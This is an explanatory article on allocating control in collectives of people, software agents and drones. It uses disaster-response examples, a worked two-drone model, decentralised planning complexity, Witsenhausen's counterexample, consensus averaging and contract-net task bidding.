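# Who holds control in collectives of humans, software and machines

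## What control means in a collective, and what is traded when it moves

A collective is a group of people, software agents or machines whose decisions jointly produce one outcome. A software agent is a program that chooses how to carry out a task without waiting for an instruction at every step. Control is the power to decide what each member of the collective does next. One member can hold it, all members can share it, or it can pass from one member to another during the work. Control engineers, roboticists, human factors specialists and, more recently, builders of language-model agents have all had to choose among these arrangements, and they have not agreed on one.

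The review article *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with an imagined disaster. First responders, aid organisations, reporters and residents are in the stricken area. Some of the organisations have drones, and residents have put up sensors. People in Japan did the same after the Fukushima accident, building and deploying more than 500 Geiger counters within two weeks. At the start of the day, participants register what they can offer (their time, a truck, medical supplies) and which tasks they want, such as searching the area near a school.

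A person or a planning program then proposes a plan, and several may do so at once. The responders accept the plan, add a waypoint, or object that it leaves out an important task, and the software replans around their objections until everyone agrees. Once the teams are out, the drones photograph a district on their own, under instruction not to disturb anyone until they have finished. A drone may still need a person's help to manoeuvre in a tight space, or may detect something that justifies an interruption. When the effort grows to hundreds of responders, volunteers and drones, the human coordinators rely more on the software to compute plans and assign tasks. They step back in on matters the software judges badly, such as how tired a rescue team is or how a complicated dig should go.

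The scenario is imagined, but five of the seven people who wrote the article later worked with others to build a disaster-response system. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, by Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, describes how the system sifts reports from the public, helps people direct several drones, plans tasks for responders on the ground and records where each piece of information came from. The team tested each part against standard baselines. A good result for one part, such as the planner, does not by itself settle who should control it.

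### Control, its allocation, and the authority to change it

Saying that a program or a drone "decides" to turn left means only that its output is enough to make the turn happen, without any other member having to act first. It is easy to tell who has control in this sense over a single action at a single instant, but much harder over a whole mission, because different members decide different things.

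Control allocation is the fuller description. It states who decides, for whom, about which goals, at a given moment. While the drones in the scenario photograph the district, each drone decides its own flight path. The responders decided earlier which district to cover. No one decides for the volunteers, whom the collective cannot order to take part. Jennings and colleagues expect people to join because of incentives such as money, public standing or interest in the cause, "rather than diktat". The statement "the drones are autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that each drone decides its own flight path until the district is done.

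Drone researchers face the same need for detail. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) argue that having one operator per vehicle stops working as a fleet grows, so an operator has to be able to set goals and limits for the whole group and still inspect, redirect or take over a single drone. They draw on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. Control in their setting differs by level, so the software may run the routine coverage of an area while a person flies one of the drones.

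The authority to reassign is the power to decide who holds control, and a member can have it without holding control at the time. An airline captain who lets the first officer fly gives up control of the aircraft's path but keeps the authority to take it back. A member can also hold control without this authority. Planning software that allocates tasks to hundreds of people holds a great deal of control, but if only the human coordinators may switch it in and out, it has no authority to reassign any of that control.

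There are weaker rights in between. The drone in the tight space can only propose that a person take over. Control moves when the person accepts, and this accepted transfer is called a handover. If the drone stopped steering before anyone had accepted, nobody would control it. Engineers treat the transfer as having its own design problems. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a technical specification from the international standards body ISO (2024), covers both the process and the cost of transferring control.

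According to Jennings and colleagues, much earlier research on mixed groups of people and software treated the authority relations between them as fixed. They wanted those relations to vary with the situation, but left open the hard question of when people need to be in control and when software should override them. Whatever the answer, some member must have the authority to apply it by reassigning control, and that authority can stay entirely fixed even in a collective that is otherwise very flexible about control.

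### Who decides and who can message whom

A diagram of who talks to whom may not show who holds control. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews the network science terms for such diagrams. A network is a set of nodes (the members) joined by edges (the connections that carry their interactions). In a fully connected network, every member is linked to every other. In a lattice, each member is linked only to a few neighbours, and in a scale-free network, a few hubs hold most of the links.

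None of these shapes determines who decides. If six drones and a commander form a fully connected network, the diagram is the same whether the commander gives orders to all six, the six vote, or each drone chooses its own course and only announces it.

The content of messages helps show who holds control. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) describes DroneResponse, a project to coordinate several partly autonomous drones in emergencies. People send mission goals and directives to single drones and to groups. The drones report their state and progress, exchange messages to coordinate, and sometimes ask for permission or guidance on a specific task. A progress report doesn't change who has control, but when a drone asks permission for a task, a person makes the decision for that task.

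The prototype by Merritt and colleagues shows how far the two can be separated. It consists of five language-model agents. The operator gives a command in ordinary words, and a Coordinator Agent works out the intent, splits the command into parts and passes them to the others. An agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents (and usually combines their results) is called an orchestrator. A Spatial Agent looks up the place on a map and the positions of the drones and responders. A Swarm Agent picks suitable drones and prepares their movements, an Events Agent tracks scheduled and recurring orders, and a Summarizer Agent writes up what happened for the operator and the system's memory.

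The work in this prototype passes through the Coordinator Agent, which controls how the job is divided among the agents. But no drone moves until the operator has previewed and confirmed the action. The paper is a position statement with a working prototype, which the team has shown controlling ground and air vehicles. It does not compare this way of dividing control with others.

The shape of the network still affects what the group concludes. In the research on human groups that Hemmatian and colleagues review, connected groups reliably reach consensus, but the consensus tracks the truth only when influence is spread widely enough. If a few prominent members dominate, the group can entrench an error. A member without any control may therefore steer the outcome by supplying what the deciding member knows. For example, an operator who approves drone flights based on a preview depends on whatever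 prepared it.

### One pair of drones under each pattern

Suppose two of the survey drones are in the air when two reports arrive, one from the school and one from a bridge. Obviously, one drone should go to each.

Under centralised control, one member or body decides for all the others. The drones send their positions, the controller assigns one to the school and one to the bridge, and the drones go. Control is centralised whether the controller is a human commander, a committee or a planning program.

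Under decentralised control, also called distributed control, each member decides for itself from local information and messages. Each drone receives the report, compares the two places by its own rule and sets off. If one drone broadcasts that it is heading for the school and the other then chooses the bridge, control is still decentralised, because the second drone could still have chosen the school.

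Hybrid control mixes these two. The controller may assign the destinations while each drone chooses its own route and avoids obstacles. Or the drones may take assignments while the radio link is good and choose their own when it drops.

### A model with two drones and two events

A small calculation shows what a collective gains and loses when control moves between the centre and the members. Each of the two events is worth 10 points if a drone reaches it at once, and loses 1 point for every minute it waits. The calculation leaves out flying time.

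The coordinator needs *d* minutes to collect the reports, decide and answer. It then sends one drone to each event. Each event has lost *d* points by that time, so the pair earns

2 × (10 − *d*) = 20 − 2*d*.

The drones acting alone lose no time, but they may both choose the same event. Call the probability of that *p*. If it happens, one event earns its 10 points and the other earns nothing. If it does not, the pair earns 20. On average the drones earn

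10*p* + 20 × (1 − *p*) = 20 − 10*p*.

The coordinator does better when 2*d* is less than 10*p*, or *d* is less than 5*p*. With *p* = 0.4, the drones average 16 points, and the coordinator beats them only if it answers in under 2 minutes.

| How the drones choose | *p* | Average earned alone | Coordinator is better if it answers within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hears the other's choice and avoids it | 0 | 20 | never better |
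| Each leans somewhat towards a different event | 0.4 | 16 | 2 minutes |
| Each picks at random | 0.5 | 15 | 2.5 minutes |
| Both follow the same rule from the same place | 1 | 10 | 5 minutes |

In the last row, two drones with the same software, map and starting point make the same choice every time, so a slow coordinator is well worth waiting for. The top row assumes that the message between the drones takes no time.

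In this model, greater urgency favours the drones because only the coordinator loses points for delay. If the events lose 2 points a minute instead of 1, the coordinator's score falls to 20 − 4*d* while the drones' average stays the same, so the coordinator has to answer within 1 minute instead of 2 to do at least as well.

Bolton and Farrell (1990) argue in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* that decentralisation is good at finding low-cost solutions but causes coordination problems, which appear as duplicated effort, delay, or both. They conclude that decentralisation is desirable when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information (things that only individual members know), and strictly undesirable for urgent problems where private information matters less.

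The two results differ because the delays arise in different places. Suppose the drones avoid duplication by waiting *w* minutes until it is clear which drone will take which event, and that this always gives the better match of drone to event. Suppose also that the coordinator answers immediately but, lacking the drones' local knowledge, loses a fixed 3 points through a worse match. With *w* = 1 and events that lose 1 point a minute, the drones lose 2 points and beat the coordinator. At 2 points a minute they lose 4, and the coordinator wins. Urgency then favours central control, as Bolton and Farrell hold. So a general claim that spread control is faster, or that central control is faster, means little unless it specifies which side waits and for what.

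In a third version, two drones that have gone to the same event notice the collision, and the spare one reaches the other event after *t* minutes. A collision then loses *t* points instead of the whole event, so the coordinator is better only when *d* is less than *pt*/2. With *p* = 0.4 and *t* = 6, the threshold is 1.2 minutes. Doubling the rate of loss doubles the losses with and without the coordinator, so the threshold stays the same as long as neither event has fallen to zero.

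A rescue commander would also care about a difference that the averages don't show. At *d* = 2 and *p* = 0.4 both arrangements average 16 points, but the coordinator always reaches both places two minutes late, while the drones reach both without delay in six cases out of ten and leave one unattended in the other four. Someone who must answer for a school left unattended may prefer the coordinator even when its delay is well over two minutes.

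The model is also simplified in other ways. Its coordinator never errs or breaks down, its radio link never fails, and its drones never report a false position. The events have equal value, and no third event arrives halfway through. No person has to understand what the drones are doing or interrupt them. The thresholds are calculated from invented numbers, not from measurements of working teams.

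### What "hybrid" can mean

The word covers two arrangements that have little in common. In a fixed mix, different members decide different things, and the division stays the same. The prototype of Merritt and colleagues handles flight this way. For every flight command, software selects the drones and prepares the movement, and a person approves it. In a switch over time, the same decision belongs to one member now and to another later. The drones that photograph a district unaided and then ask a responder to guide them past a building are an example.

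In the two-drone model, switching control between the coordinator and the drones can earn more than leaving it with either. Suppose the coordinator answers in 1 minute on half of all missions and in 4 minutes on the other half, when the radio link is poor, and *p* stays at 0.4. A collective that always uses the coordinator earns 18 points when the link is good and 12 when it is poor, an average of 15. One that always leaves the drones alone averages 16. One that uses the coordinator when the link is good and leaves the drones alone when it is poor averages 17.

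The collective gains that extra point only if some member knows which state the link is in and has the authority to act on it. The handover must also be quick. If settling who decides holds up both drones for half a minute on every mission, the collective loses 1 point each time and is back at 16. Some designs fix the handovers in advance, using transfer-of-control strategies that pass a decision to another member if the first does not answer in time. Others let the members work out during the mission who should decide.

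Hemmatian and colleagues call a network "hybrid" if it contains both people and AI agents. Because the word describes membership, a hybrid group in this sense can be wholly centralised, with one person or program deciding everything. A swarm made up only of drones can also be under hybrid control. A finding that "hybrid teams did better" may therefore concern who belonged to the team, how its members divided the decisions, or whether that division changed during the task, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

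### Where the positions part

Designers and researchers defend four positions on who should hold control. Some want a single controller, because only a member that sees the whole task can keep the others from duplicating or undoing each other's work. Others want to spread control among the members, so that each can act at once on what it sees and the group does not depend on any one of them. A third group thinks that no allocation suits an entire mission, so the collective should itself reassign control as conditions change. A fourth wants people to have final authority over the machines' decisions. This fourth position is mainly about who has the authority to reassign control, so its holders can accept a central planner or a swarm as long as a person can overrule it.

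Arrangements of control differ in four ways. The first is how well they perform on different kinds of task. The second is what happens to the collective when a member drops out, a message is lost or the controller itself fails. The third is whether the people involved can tell who is in control at a given moment and take control back in time to make a difference. The fourth is how easily an entity can take over, meaning gain control that the collective's rules did not give it, which may be easier under some arrangements than others.

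## The case for a single controller

A controller that gets all the members' information instantly, without using any resources, can always do at least as well as members who decide for themselves, because it can make the same decisions they would. This is the strongest argument for putting control in one place, and it holds for any task and any number of members.

### The imitation argument

Each member *i* of a collective has seen a sequence of observations *o*ᵢ and follows a rule *δ*ᵢ that turns that sequence into an action. The list of all these rules is a joint policy. The proof has four steps.

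1. Take the best joint policy that the separate members could follow.
2. Have every member send each observation to the controller as it comes in.
3. The controller computes *δ*₁(*o*₁), *δ*₂(*o*₂) and so on, and sends each member its own result as an order.
4. Every member now does exactly what it would have done alone, in every situation, so the collective earns exactly the same.

The controller therefore has at least one policy that does as well as the members' best joint policy. If a rule involves chance, the controller can draw the random number itself. It may also have better policies, since it can make one member's action depend on what another member has seen. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) uses the same step in a longer proof, treating two members with a joint policy as one controller that receives pairs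 of observations and issues pairs of actions.

The two-drone model agrees: the drones acting alone can at best tie with a coordinator that answers without delay.

The proof assumes that messages are complete, instant and take no resources to send, and that the controller has unlimited computing power. If a drone's camera sees more than its radio can carry, the controller cannot copy a rule that uses the missing detail. If messages take time, the controller copies the members' actions late and may perform worse. If messages can take any length of time, members cannot reach common knowledge, in which each knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) cites this result from Halpern and Moses. Members must also obey the controller, and volunteers in a disaster may not.

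Some collectives of language-model agents come close to meeting these conditions, because the agents are often the same model working under different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a version of the proof for them. One agent takes on each role in turn within a single conversation, using that role's instructions. It produces the same distribution of transcripts as the separate agents if the tools give the same result for the same input, who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tool results, and the model picks its words by a fixed rule or from shared random numbers. The single agent can also reuse stored computation for text it has already processed, which separate agents would have to process again.

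In tests on seven benchmarks, from programming to travel planning, the single agent matched the multi-agent workflows at lower cost. The agents ran on small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026. The proof does not cover collectives that combine different models, and it compares only the agents' output. An agent that plays five roles in turn loses whatever time five agents would have saved by working at once, and its conversation keeps growing unless it summarises the earlier parts.

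### How much harder planning becomes when members see different things

The imitation argument shows that separate members can't do better than a single controller. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, shows that their best joint policy can also be much harder to find.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one decision-maker acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each move, and a number of steps called the horizon. The decision-maker sees the current state exactly and chooses actions to maximize the expected total reward. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker gets only observations that depend on the state, such as noisy sensor readings, and must act on the observations so far.

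The decentralised form, the Dec-POMDP, has several decision-makers. Each chooses among its own actions using only its own observations, while the next state and the shared reward depend on all of their actions. A Dec-POMDP with one decision-maker is a POMDP.

Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a given model has a policy whose expected total reward is at least a given value, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. They compare their result for the decentralised form of the problem with earlier results for a single controller. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it.

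| Model | Who sees what | Complexity class | Meaning for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One controller sees the state | P-complete | Time grows as a power of the model's size, so planning is feasible for fairly large models |
| POMDP | One controller sees partial observations | PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but the known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more members | Each member sees only its own observations | NEXP-complete | No method can be fast on every case, and the worst cases probably take more than exponential time |

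The last row is stronger than the one above it because NEXP-complete problems have been proved to lack fast solutions, while most theorists expect the same of PSPACE problems but nobody has proved it. Two members are enough to put a problem in the NEXP-complete class, even if their combined observations would reveal the state completely. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that exact planning may in practice take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

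Planning is easier for a single controller because it can choose the best actions for each history of observations separately. Suppose two members each receive one of two observations between steps and choose one of two actions at every step. Over three steps, each member can face 7 different histories, which allows 2⁷ = 128 rules, or 16,384 pairs of rules. Over five steps, each can face 31 histories, and there are 2⁶² pairs of rules, more than four quintillion. A controller that sees both observations faces 21 joint histories over three steps and 341 over five. Working back from the last step, it compares four pairs of actions for each history, which makes 84 comparisons for three steps and 1,364 for five. Separate members cannot plan this way, because the best action for one depends on the rule the other follows in situations the first cannot tell apart.

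Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a board of a given size can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. The size of a board with a million squares along each side takes only about 20 binary digits to write, so a full tiling is vastly longer than the puzzle's description. In the matching two-member task, each member learns the position of one randomly drawn square and must name a tile for it. The pair loses points if their tiles break a rule. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. A controller who knew both squares would need only two tiles that fit together.

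These results are stronger evidence against separate information than against separate action. A central planner that works out rules for all the members beforehand and then lets them act alone still faces the full Dec-POMDP problem. If the members instead share every observation immediately, they avoid that harder problem, no matter who gives the orders.

The classes also describe worst cases and exact optima, but a rescue team may be content with a good plan. Planning can be hard for a single controller too. Six drones that can each be in any of 100 places have a trillion joint positions, so a method whose running time grows as a power of that number is slow. If the task has no final step, planning is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case) for both a single controller with partial observations and a decentralised collective.

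### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The difficulty appears even in a problem with one number to control and two decisions. Control engineers had a proof that the best rule is linear for systems with linear dynamics (each new state is a weighted sum of earlier quantities), bell-curve noise and a quadratic cost (the penalty grows with the square of the error). A linear rule makes the correction proportional to the measurement, plus perhaps a constant. Some engineers conjectured that the best rule was linear in general. But Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out that the proof covered only a single station with perfect memory, and he built a case with two controllers where the best rule is not linear.

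The system starts at a random value *x*₀ with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The early controller sees *x*₀ exactly and adds a correction *u*₁. The late controller sees only the new value plus random noise *v* with standard deviation 1, and subtracts a correction *u*₂:

*x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁,  *y* = *x*₁ + *v*,  *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂.

The two controllers must together minimise the expected value of *k*²*u*₁² + *x*₂². The early controller has perfect information, but every correction it makes adds to this sum, while the late controller can act without penalty but has only a noisy measurement. They cannot communicate.

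In the standard test case, *σ* = 5 and *k* = 0.2, so *k*² = 0.04. If the early controller does nothing, the late controller can reduce the expected squared error to 25/26, or about 0.962. If the early controller cancels *x*₀ completely, the penalty for its action is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best pair of linear rules gives a total penalty of 0.96, only slightly less than when the early controller does nothing.

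In Witsenhausen's alternative, the early controller pushes every positive start to +5 and every negative start to −5. The average squared push is 2 × 25 × (1 − √(2/π)), or about 10.1, which adds 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.404 to the total. The late controller then only has to tell +5 from −5 through noise of size 1. It almost never gets this wrong, so the total stays at about 0.404.

Linear rules do badly here because they stretch or shrink the whole range of starting values, so neighbouring values stay close together and the noise blurs them. Moving the values onto well-separated levels lets the early controller's action carry a message as well as a correction. Rules with more levels do better. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reached a cost of 0.16692462, the lowest known at the time.

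A single controller with a memory would reduce the cost to zero by leaving *x*₀ alone at the early stage, remembering it, and subtracting it exactly at the late stage. The whole cost of 0.167 therefore comes from splitting the job between two controllers who see different things. The split also makes the best rules very hard to find. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair exists but didn't know what it was. His computer experiments suggested that the problem has many, perhaps infinitely many, points where a gradual search can stall. According to *Joint Communication and Control* (2024), the cause is that the late controller does not know what the early one saw.

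Linear rules are still optimal in some cases, and Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have found exactly which. If *σ* is at most ½, linear rules are optimal for every *k*. For larger *σ* they are optimal only if *k* is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as *σ* grows. At *σ* = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the test case's *k* of 0.2. Lu and Li searched directly for better rules at 192 pairs of values and found them at 39, all where their theory predicts them. At another 67 points the theory predicts better rules but the searches found none, which Lu and Li attribute to the gains being confined to rare starting values. The paper is a preprint, and Lu and Li wrote its detailed derivations with the help of an AI model, so others still need to check the proof.

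The best rule also depends on how performance is measured. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, shows that linear rules are best for the same system under the induced norm, which measures the worst amplification of a disturbance instead of the average cost.

*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that linear rules become optimal again if the two controllers can communicate over a channel that is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. The imitation argument makes nearly the same assumptions. With a noisy channel, nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the problem's other parameters. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, conclude that the core difficulty remains when the controllers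 can communicate.

This result supports the case for a single controller but also complicates it. Witsenhausen expected the difficulty he identified to matter most where stations are far apart or moving, as in space missions, air traffic and high-speed ground transport. A central controller is also least able to rely on complete and instant messages in those settings.

### One plan, and one party to stop

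A single controller has practical advantages even when its decisions are not the best possible. Results pass through one place, so a good check there can catch an error before other members build on it. There is also only one plan, so a responder who notices that nobody is covering the school can point to the omission and have it corrected once. When six drones follow six separate rules, no single rule shows the omission, and someone has to work out what the rules will produce together to find it.

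A single controller also gives people one party to instruct or stop. Stopping six independent drones requires a message to reach each one, whereas stopping their shared controller requires only one message. This halts the drones only if they are designed to wait for fresh orders instead of carrying on with the last ones, and drones designed this way will also halt whenever the controller breaks down.

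*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) cites earlier language-model systems, including SWE-agent, as evidence that one controller with tools is already competitive. It also cites the argument that adding agents is worthwhile only if the benefit of coordination exceeds the overhead of the extra communication.

### The bottleneck and the price of layers

The main objection is that everything has to pass through the controller, whose capacity is limited. Suppose a controller can handle 10 reports a minute on average, and every drone sends one a minute. If reports arrive at random and handling times also vary at random, a standard formula gives the average time from a report's arrival to its answer as 1/(10 − *r*) minutes, where *r* is the number of reports per minute. This is 12 seconds with five drones and one minute with nine. At 9.5 reports a minute it reaches two minutes, the delay at which the coordinator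 in the two-drone model lost its advantage for *p* = 0.4. With ten or more drones, the queue grows without limit.

Defenders of central control reply that controllers can be arranged in layers. For example, 64 drones can be divided into eight groups of eight, each with its own controller, and a top controller can direct the eight group controllers. A group controller gets eight reports a minute and answers in 30 seconds on average. If each group controller sends up one summary a minute, the top controller also answers in 30 seconds on average. Each drone and each group controller still takes orders from a single controller.

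Part of the original case for a single controller no longer holds under layered control. The top controller receives eight summaries instead of 64 reports, so it cannot copy a rule that depends on a detail the summaries leave out, and the imitation argument does not apply to it. The group controllers make some decisions themselves, which makes layered control a fixed form of hybrid control. The coordination problem can also return between group controllers. If a report comes from a school on the border between two districts, both may send a drone, or each may leave it to the other. Referring the question to the top controller avoids this, but the answer then takes about a minute instead of 30 seconds.

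Layers also make planning harder if the groups rarely share what they know. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier planning method for agents that share their information every *K* steps. The number of states it has to consider grows doubly exponentially with *K*. A workable method exists when agents share at every step, even if the information takes one step to arrive. Frequent summaries therefore keep planning manageable but also lengthen the top controller's queue. If the eight group controllers reported every 48 seconds instead of every 60, the top controller would receive ten summaries a minute and never catch up.

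## The case for spreading control among the members

In the imitation argument, the controller has everyone's information from the start. The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, rejected this assumption. He agreed that if one mind knew all the relevant facts, finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts exist only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, scattered among many people. To treat them as all known to a single mind, he wrote, is "to assume the problem away".

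### Knowledge that is local and short-lived

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might be the best holder of scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with what people know about their own place and moment. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is hard to pass upwards because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, when a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions that rely on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

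Hayek thought the man on the spot needs more than local knowledge, because he also has to fit his decisions to everyone else's. Hayek argued that the price system lets him do this. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it now costs more. They use less of it, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn, though hardly any of them know whether a mine closed or a new use for tin appeared.

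This argument rests on examples about people and applies only partly to machines. A drone can send all its photographs, given enough time and radio capacity, whereas a shipper may not be able to write down everything he knows. For robots, the case depends mostly on delay and capacity. Suppose a drone sees a person in a river flowing at 1.5 metres a second. If a coordinator takes two minutes to answer, the person is 180 metres downstream when the order arrives. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) makes the same point about drones spread over several kilometres, where information is out of date when it arrives even if the link has plenty of capacity.

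IRIDIA, a Brussels laboratory that works on swarm robotics, defines a swarm as a highly redundant group of robots that sense and communicate only locally and have no access to global information. The group's behaviour comes from each robot's interactions with its neighbours and surroundings. Central control is sometimes impossible. Zhou and Hunt mention small research robots whose radios are too weak for it, a swarm of a thousand robots that no planner could handle, and missions in caves and the deep ocean.

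Local communication also lets a group grow. A central controller that can handle ten reports a minute is overwhelmed by ten drones that each report more than once a minute, but a drone that exchanges messages with four neighbours has the same load in a group of 30 as in a group of 3,000.

Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2021), in *Swarm Robotics*, say the field aims to build systems that are more robust, fault-tolerant and flexible than single robots. That comparison doesn't show whether a swarm does better than an equally large group under one controller. They also say the field is still moving from abstract studies towards engineering practice, and expect farming, infrastructure inspection and defence to be among the uses that drive it over the next three decades.

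### Agreement by averaging

Members that act separately may still need to agree on a number, such as a common heading or an estimate of how fast floodwater is rising. They can do this without a controller if each one repeatedly moves its own number towards its neighbours' numbers:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + *ε* Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the number member *i* holds at step *t*, the sum is over the neighbours *j* with which it exchanges messages, and *ε* is a small positive step size.

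Suppose three drones estimate the rise of the water in centimetres an hour. Drone A holds 2, B holds 5 and C holds 11. They form a line, so B exchanges messages with both of the others, while A and C cannot reach each other. With *ε* = 0.3, the first step is

- A: 2 + 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 2.9
- B: 5 + 0.3 × (2 − 5) + 0.3 × (11 − 5) = 5.9
- C: 11 + 0.3 × (5 − 11) = 9.2

and repeating it gives these values:

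| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.99 | 8.21 |
| 5 | 5.24 | 6.00 | 6.76 |
| 10 | 5.87 | 6.00 | 6.13 |

The values tend to 6, the average of 2, 5 and 11. In the first step, the link between A and B moves 0.9 from B to A, and the link between B and C moves 1.8 from C to B. Links only move amounts between drones, so the total stays at 18, and three equal values that add up to 18 must each be 6.

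*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives the conditions for this to work. The network must be connected, meaning that a chain of links joins every member to every other. The step size, *ε*, must be greater than 0 and less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any member has. B has the most neighbours, two, so any positive *ε* below 0.5 is safe.

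That limit is slightly stricter than necessary. *The fastest linearly converging discrete-time average consensus using buffered information* (2022) gives the exact limit for two-way links as 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a table with each member's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two members share a link. For the three drones its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, so the limit is 2/3. With *ε* = 0.7, B lands 1.1 above the average after one step, 1.21 below it after two and 1.33 above it after three, and the swings keep growing.

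The second-smallest eigenvalue, *λ*₂, called the algebraic connectivity, determines how fast the group approaches its average. Each step multiplies the group's distance from the average by at most 1 − *ελ*₂, as long as *ε* is not close to its limit. For the line, *λ*₂ is 1, so each step removes at least 30% of the remaining distance.

If some links carry messages in only one direction, the members still agree as long as a chain of links leads from every member to every other, but they generally settle on a weighted average in which some count for more than others. The rule relies on everyone following it, since a single member that never updates its value draws all the others to that value.

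### Allocating tasks by bidding

The contract net uses a form of bidding to settle questions such as which drone goes to the school and which to the bridge. Averaging cannot settle these, because each drone needs a different answer. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem.

Suppose drone A finds that someone should search the school roof for people, but it has no heat camera.

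1. **Announcement.** A broadcasts a short description of the task, the requirement for a heat camera, the facts a bid must contain (here the flying time) and a deadline of 20 seconds.
2. **Bids.** C is one minute away but has no heat camera, so it does not answer. B bids with a flying time of 3 minutes and D with 5.
3. **Award.** A compares the bids and awards the task to B, which flies to the school and reports back when it has finished.

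For this task A is the manager and B the contractor. Any drone can take either role, or both at once for different tasks. B could split the roof in two and announce one half as a new task, becoming the manager of a smaller contract. A can award the contract before the deadline if a good enough bid arrives early, and it can cancel the contract later.

Smith simulated a network of sensors and computers that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. The sensor nodes and managers choose each other, and neither needs information about the other's criteria. Each sensor node bids to the nearest manager, to keep communication easy, while each manager selects sensors of different types spread across its district.

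A contract creates a small centre of control that lasts as long as the task. A decides who searches the roof, and B can't refuse the award because its bid is binding. The arrangement as a whole is decentralised because every member can announce tasks and decide for itself whether to bid.

Smith called his detailed design choices tentative. A node with several open bids may win more than one, and the tasks then queue there while other nodes stand idle. Letting nodes refuse awards would prevent this but take extra messages. Allowing only one open bid at a time would also prevent it, but nodes would then waste time waiting to learn that they had lost. Broadcasts can also saturate the radio channel as the group grows. Smith's remedies include addressing announcements to fewer nodes and, when most nodes are busy, having the idle ones announce that they are available instead. He thought the protocol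 best suited to problems that break into fairly independent parts.

### Duplicated work and the missing overview

Bidding stops two drones from taking the same announced task, but two drones can still discover the same school and each announce it. If neither hears the other, the school is searched twice. Defenders of distributed control reply that members within range can compare announcements before awarding any task, which lowers *p*, the chance of a collision in the two-drone model. Between groups that have lost contact, *p* is unchanged.

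Good messages don't guarantee a good allocation either. Suppose a job at the bridge, which also needs a heat camera, is announced at the same moment as the school job. B is 3 minutes from the school and 4 from the bridge. D is 5 minutes from the school and 12 from the bridge. Each bids for the nearer job, the school, and A chooses B. D is left with the bridge, and the two drones fly for 15 minutes in total. Sending B to the bridge and D to the school would have taken 9. B received both announcements and followed a sensible rule, but it had no information about how far D was from the bridge. Bids that listed the flying time to every open job would have revealed the better match, but the messages would have been longer, and the manager or pair of managers would have had to consider both jobs together.

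Hayek's reply to this kind of example is that members need only a summary of what is happening elsewhere, as the users of tin do. But a summary loses information wherever it is made. After ten steps of averaging, all three drones have the same estimate, that the water is rising by about 6 centimetres an hour, and A cannot tell from this figure that C measured 11. If the street below C is about to flood, only C can act on it, provided it has kept its original reading. So the objection that no member has the whole picture is strongest when the right action in one place depends on details from another, and weak when each place can be dealt with using local facts alone.

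### How long agreement takes

Averaging can be very slow in large groups. With *ε* = 0.3, cutting the disagreement to a tenth takes seven steps in a line of three members and about 700 in a line of 30. In the general guarantee given by the tutorial *Fast Algorithms for Distributed Optimization and Hypothesis Testing* (2016), the share of the squared error removed at each step also falls with the square of the number of members. Agreement can take even longer when links come and go. According to *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control*, if the time such links need to connect the whole group grows in proportion to its size, the worst-case time to agree grows faster than exponentially.

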